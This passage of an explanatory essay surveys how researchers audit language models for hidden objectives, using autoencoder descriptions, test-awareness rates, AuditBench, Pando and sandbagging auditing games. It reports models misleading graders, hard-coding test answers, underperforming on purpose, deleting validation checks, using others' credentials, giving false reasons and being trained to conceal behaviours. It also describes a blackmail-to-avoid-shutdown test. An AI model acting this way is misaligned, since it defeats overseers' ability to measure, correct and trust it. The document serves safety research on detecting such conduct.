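1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

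This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could invent a private code. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

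The tool's most persuasive success involved a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not, and they found such data. The model had apparently learned to pick up faint signs of a user's native language. These signs resemble a spurious feature, but an auditor listing likely features probably wouldn't have included them.

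In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's visible output contained no such reasoning.

The researchers also returned to Anthropic's auditing game, in which the model exploits reward-model errors, and trained an autoencoder for that model on generic text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI auditor with the autoencoder and no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description that connected the chocolate to known reward-model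 biases.

That success depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers trained this autoencoder just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through had features related to individual biases but none related to reward models. An auditor of a new model would have to try several layers and train a separate autoencoder for each, which takes a lot of compute.

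### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Anthropic also used the tool to check whether a model recognized that it was being tested without saying so. In one test, Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but one of the tool's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

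To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The rate was 16% of runs in a test for destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test, 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% of real claude.ai conversations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion.

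Nobody can directly observe whether the model had recognised the test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, the measure stayed the same or fell in all 11 evaluations they tried.

Counting a response as aware on the strength of one description in 50 brings back the false-alarm problem. If each description wrongly mentioned a test 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, then

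1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 40%

of harmless conversations would count as aware. The rate of under 1% on real conversations implies, on the same assumption, that fewer than one description in about 5,000 made this mistake. Unlike a million separate features, these descriptions came with a large set of ordinary conversations on which to measure false alarms.

Misses are harder to rule out. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even tokens next to an explicit mention of the test often had descriptions that didn't refer to it. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token response carried a detectable sign, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

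Reading every token is rarely practical. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens of descriptions. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and audits of agents often involve transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens.

The descriptions also contain invented details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text, and another named a historical source that the passage didn't cite. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check a quotation against the transcript but can't check a claim about the model's motives that way, so Anthropic tries to confirm findings with independent methods before trusting them.

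### Frontier audits in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. For years it mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

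Anthropic wants monitors that read activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator of such a case already knows what the model did and roughly when, so the search can begin at a few tokens instead of a million features, which removes much of the scale problem.

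OpenAI's auditor agents look for failures from outside the model. According to the company's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, the agents change a task or its environment, watch what the model does, and use the result to design the next attempt. OpenAI gives them considerable computing power because some failures are too rare to appear in ordinary use. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting validation checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Staff confirm such findings and turn some of them into fixed tests for later models.

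MAIA and SAIA work much like OpenAI's agents when they edit a picture and measure the response, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention reading units or activations. OpenAI's agents also have to test models that may recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise with dog pictures. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so an auditor can't assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

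### What is left for single units

Reading every unit of a frontier model is a poor way to start an audit, but single units become useful once an auditor has narrowed the search. In one of Anthropic's cases, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but testers had rigged the code-execution tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Output from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, so the researchers traced individual features to check. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

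Comparing two versions of a model can also narrow the search. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. They report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs no sparse autoencoder or labelled examples. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually did worse than a classifier trained for the task.

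A company that audits its own model can normally compare it with earlier versions, unlike a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier. If the comparison narrows a million neurons to 50, a 1% false-alarm rate again produces half a false alarm on average, and an agent can test each neuron as MAIA did. Practice on image classifiers would be most useful at this stage, because auditors again need to distrust a label until an experiment supports it. But the comparison could miss an objective that training had spread over thousands of neurons, changing each only a little.

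## Adversarial pressure: when the model is trained not to reveal the flaw

Training can spread an objective thinly over thousands of neurons, which makes it hard to find even when nobody means to hide it. An audit is harder still when the experimenters or the model work against the auditor. Testbeds differ in the source and strength of this pressure.

### Four levels of pressure

Ordinary training does not pressure a classifier to hide its flaws. The network that MAIA audited relied on backgrounds because that reduced its training error, and its training did not reward it for hiding this from an auditor. The same is true of classifiers that rely on backgrounds in Waterbirds, plasters in skin photographs or bird feeders in ImageNet.

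Adversarial pressure begins when an outsider plants the flaw. Someone planting a trojan, as Casper and colleagues did, chooses one that ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal. But the trained classifier responds to a trigger such as a fork in the same way no matter who is testing it. The language models that Treutlein and colleagues trained as overt saboteurs also belong at this level.

Experimenters can also train the model not to reveal the flaw. Anthropic did this with the model that put chocolate in recipes, and so did the researchers who built the open copy. An auditor can't rely on such a model's descriptions of itself. The training may also remove other signs of the flaw, which is probably why two methods that had worked on the original model failed on the copy.

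At the highest level, a model conceals something of its own accord because it expects disclosure to interfere with its goals. No testbed offers this kind of concealment with ground truth. If researchers train the model to conceal something, the pressure comes from them, and if they don't, they usually can't prove what it was hiding. There are signs of some of the behaviours involved. Anthropic found, using its natural language autoencoders, that Claude models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. But misbehaviour alone doesn't show that a model has a hidden objective, so such cases can't be used to score an auditor who claims to have found one.

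### AuditBench: 56 models that don't confess

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare audit tools on 56 models trained not to confess. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third becomes more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

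The researchers instilled each behaviour by training one set of models on conversations that demonstrate it and another on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning for a weaker effect or KTO for a stronger one. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. According to a March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger training reduced the confession rate from about 9% of test prompts to about 1% for models trained on demonstrations, and from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents.

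This training changed what the models' replies disclosed about their behaviours, but the behaviours remained. If a model compliments the user in every reply, an auditor can detect that from the replies without the model disclosing it.

The auditor in these experiments is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it has one extra tool. At the end of each run it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of them describes it. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

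| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one simple black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, and in text completion it continues a text with no chat format. These three are also the simple tools in the second row, where they made no difference. They helped when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

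Success rates varied widely between kinds of model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind, which was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which was trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. The best tool, text completion, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it averaged only about 31% on the two kinds trained on demonstrations. On the hardest kind, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

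Nobody knows which of these groups most resembles a frontier model with a hidden objective. A company that tested its tools only on models trained on documents could become far too confident in those tools.

The stronger training also gave some models an unintended flaw. A mistake in the data taught them to continue past the end of an answer and invent the user's next message. The researchers noticed this when they used a language model to scan 11,060 audit transcripts and found invented messages in about a fifth of them. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments, so the success rates in the table come from the corrected models. An agent that had reported the invented messages would have been right about the model but scored nothing, the problem Hubinger foresaw for auditing games.

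Most of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench are more like habits than objectives. Flattery, for example, looks much the same wherever it appears, whereas the chocolate behaviour in Anthropic's game was one of 52 that served a single purpose. The model that secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it is closer to having an objective.

### Where white-box tools helped and where they hurt

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On the easiest kind of model, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. On models that combined demonstrations with the weaker training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without them. After the stronger training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained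 on demonstrations.

It isn't obvious why training a model not to reveal a behaviour should make tools that read its activations less effective. One possible reason is that the training changes how the model processes questions meant to draw out hidden behaviour, as well as how it answers them. The tools mostly read activations on 50 general questions of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude only that how useful these tools are depends heavily on how the experimenters trained the model.

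A white-box tool clearly helped in one case. A model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation expressed this only when someone raised specific legislation, and an agent with chat alone discovered it in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

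White-box tools did not help with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. User sampling with generated prompts found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training, because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output pointed to the true behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three main causes.

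In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it could use prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misalignment, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. With summaries from Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours.

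Relevant evidence helped only if the agent could form the right hypothesis from it. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests it couldn't pass honestly. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported it as flattery.

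A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make fewer of these mistakes, and the researchers think the gap may narrow. Image audits such as MAIA's largely avoid this gap because their task is easier. MAIA only had to choose between two labels for each unit. A good score on that task is weak evidence that an agent would know what to do with a surprising feature in a model it had never seen.

### Pando: models that give false reasons

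AuditBench doesn't isolate the effect of an untruthful explanation, because its models differ in many other ways. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control the explanation directly. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Every prompt lists ten named fields, such as the car's colour and horsepower, and the model's secret rule depends on one to four of them.

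The models come in three versions. The first gives its true rule when asked for a reason, the second has had no training in giving reasons, and the third confidently cites a false rule based on entirely different fields. For example, the third might base its decision on one field, such as whether anyone is logging its actions, but cite another, such as which tools were available.

Pando's task is close to a spurious-feature audit. A photograph of a dog also has attributes, such as the breed, the background and the collar, and the auditor wants to know which of them determine the label. Auditing a model that gives no reasons is roughly like auditing an image classifier. Models that give false reasons add adversarial pressure while leaving the rest of the task the same. Pando is easier in one respect, because the auditor gets a list of all ten fields, while an image auditor may not have thought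 of the background.

An AI agent received ten examples of a model's decisions and, in most versions, one extra source of information. It then had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

| Extra information | True reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
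| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how much the answer would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the network contribute to the output. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of about two points.

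Asking the model for its reasons was the best method when it answered truthfully, but when it gave false ones, an agent that relied on them did slightly worse than one with only the ten examples. Relevance patching was barely affected and beat the examples alone by 3.7 points. Plain gradients also helped in all three versions, by just under 3 points, but the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit in any version.

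Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any such tool can help. If *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples, the model's reasons and the new input, then

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2),

with *I* measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that adds 0.01 nats can improve the best possible predictions by at most 7 percentage points. If a model fully explains its rule, *I* is close to zero, and even a perfect tool has nothing to add. Testing interpretability on models that explain themselves honestly can therefore make a good tool look useless. It can also flatter a poor tool if the comparison doesn't give the black-box auditor the same chance to ask for reasons.

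To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined what determined the scores each tool gave the fields. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the secret rule explained about 56% of the variation in scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, belonging to the rule explained about 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens was mostly detecting that the prompt mentioned a colour, whether or not the model used the colour to decide. Similarly, a unit labelled "beach" in a dog classifier may have no effect on the classifier's answers.

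Gradient methods are related to the saliency maps that misled people about image classifiers. They probably do better in Pando because the researchers add up the scores for each named field and test the result by its predictions, so nobody has to judge whether a heat map looks convincing. To adapt the method to photographs, researchers would first have to divide each picture into meaningful parts.

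Even the best tool left much of the task unsolved. On rules that used four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%. The researchers also had an AI research agent try to improve the results, but after 78 experiments it had gained only one or two points over relevance patching. The models are small, and the auditor couldn't choose the examples. If it could, it might change one field at a time and see how the answer changed, as MAIA did with backgrounds, and so need gradients less.

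### A game about deliberate underperformance

An auditor who can test the model's behaviour directly can easily ignore a false explanation. Concealment is more serious when the behaviour itself is misleading. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as computer hacking, to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model deliberately does badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it may get too few safeguards.

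In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which of them were underperforming. Two of the models imitated a weaker model on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that these models could do better. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

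In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
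| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for a harmless one.

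The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made little effort to win. With 40 person-hours and mostly black-box methods, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the harmless ones. In the later game, better imitation and distracting habits were enough to reverse the result, even though the blue team had more time and tools.

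The blue team's expectations misled it about Yew, a small Llama model with inactive layers added. The team thought Yew was a larger model, so it found Yew's genuine mistakes suspicious. An auditor of dog classifiers seldom has to ask whether a network is really bad at recognising corgis or only appears to be.

### What the probes found

The most promising white-box method in the game was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The blue team trained each model's probe on true and false statements that the model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe gave elevated scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on them. Later checks with the password confirmed that the scores were higher when Cedar was underperforming.

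They had some reason for caution, because double negatives also triggered the probes and made harmless Baobab look deceptive. When Pahde and colleagues used much the same tool to find plasters in skin photographs, an expert could correct its mistakes by looking at the pictures. But in the game, the auditors could see that double negatives were raising the scores and had no clean way to remove the effect. The probe for Oak never worked, though the team's own checks stopped it from relying on that probe.

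After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. They found features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. An auditor might take these as a warning, but the ordinary Llama model's most active feature on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model had not explicitly refused anything. The researchers disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped during the game.

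The blue team's best method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from a test and measure how much its score on the whole test improved. This exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but it would probably have worked, since later analysis found a gain of 35 points on the hacking test. The same training raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a set of science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

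Training is therefore better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains that detection still matters because a model that underperforms on purpose might be deceptive in other ways. Both accounts also warn that the password produced something more like a reflex than a plan. A model with a real motive would probably have to reason about when to fail, and that reasoning might expose it. It might also perform well on anything that looked like training and still fail elsewhere.

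### Audits that train the model

Newer tools also use training to expose hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, rely on the idea that a model should need less training to show a behaviour openly if it already has it in some situations. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allow only a random share *p* of the trainable weights to change. The result is

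*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training a share *p*) / (strength after training all the weights).

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it couldn't have run, a flaw that nobody planted. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model.

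The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model, although the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but does need to suspect the behaviour and supply examples. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to uncover hidden behaviours without the auditor having to suspect one first. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes any of these models describe what it has learned. With this add-on, an agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Both figures predate the benchmark's correction, so they can't be compared with the 58.0% for text completion. The add-on also produces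 reports of behaviours the model doesn't have, especially when the model has none of the kind the add-on was trained to report.

Its results on the open copy of Anthropic's chocolate model are more informative. With the add-on, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours, up from two without it, but never said that it was trying to get a high score from a reward model. An auditor would have had a good list of habits but still needed to infer the objective. On Cedar and Oak, 33.0% of answers with the add-on reported some kind of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that weren't underperforming. The difference is a real signal, but only weak evidence that a particular model is underperforming.

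One improvement to these add-ons adapts a technique for training image classifiers, in which researchers blend two pictures and their labels to create extra training examples. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) instead blends the weights of two language models and trains the add-on to describe both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. The result shows that a training technique can carry over from images to hidden behaviours, but not that skill at auditing does.

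### Could an image testbed supply the missing pressure?

Some of the pressure would be easy to add to an image audit. Much of the difficulty in the underperformance game came from the harmless models, and organisers could copy that by training a set of dog classifiers, only some of which rely on the background. They could give the others a unit that responds strongly to snow without affecting the answer. Auditors would lose points for reporting a flaw in a sound classifier. MAIA faced no such penalty for rejecting useful units.

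Explanations of image models can also be misleading by design, so an image testbed could include explanations that the auditor shouldn't trust.

A closer match to Pando would be a model that takes images as input and answers in words. Researchers could train one version to give its true reason for calling a dog a corgi, and another to cite the dog's ears when it actually relies on the beach in the background. They could check an auditor's answer by changing the background, which would give firmer ground truth than most tests of language models have. This testbed would show whether measuring each feature's influence still works when the input isn't already divided into ten named fields.

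Such an audit would still test whether an auditor can find a feature that a model has learned not to mention. A dog classifier can't hide its reliance on beach backgrounds for reasons of its own, because it has no expectations about what an auditor would do after finding it. A more capable model that takes images as input might have such expectations, but they would come from the same abilities that make language models hard to audit. The images would mainly make its answers easier to check.
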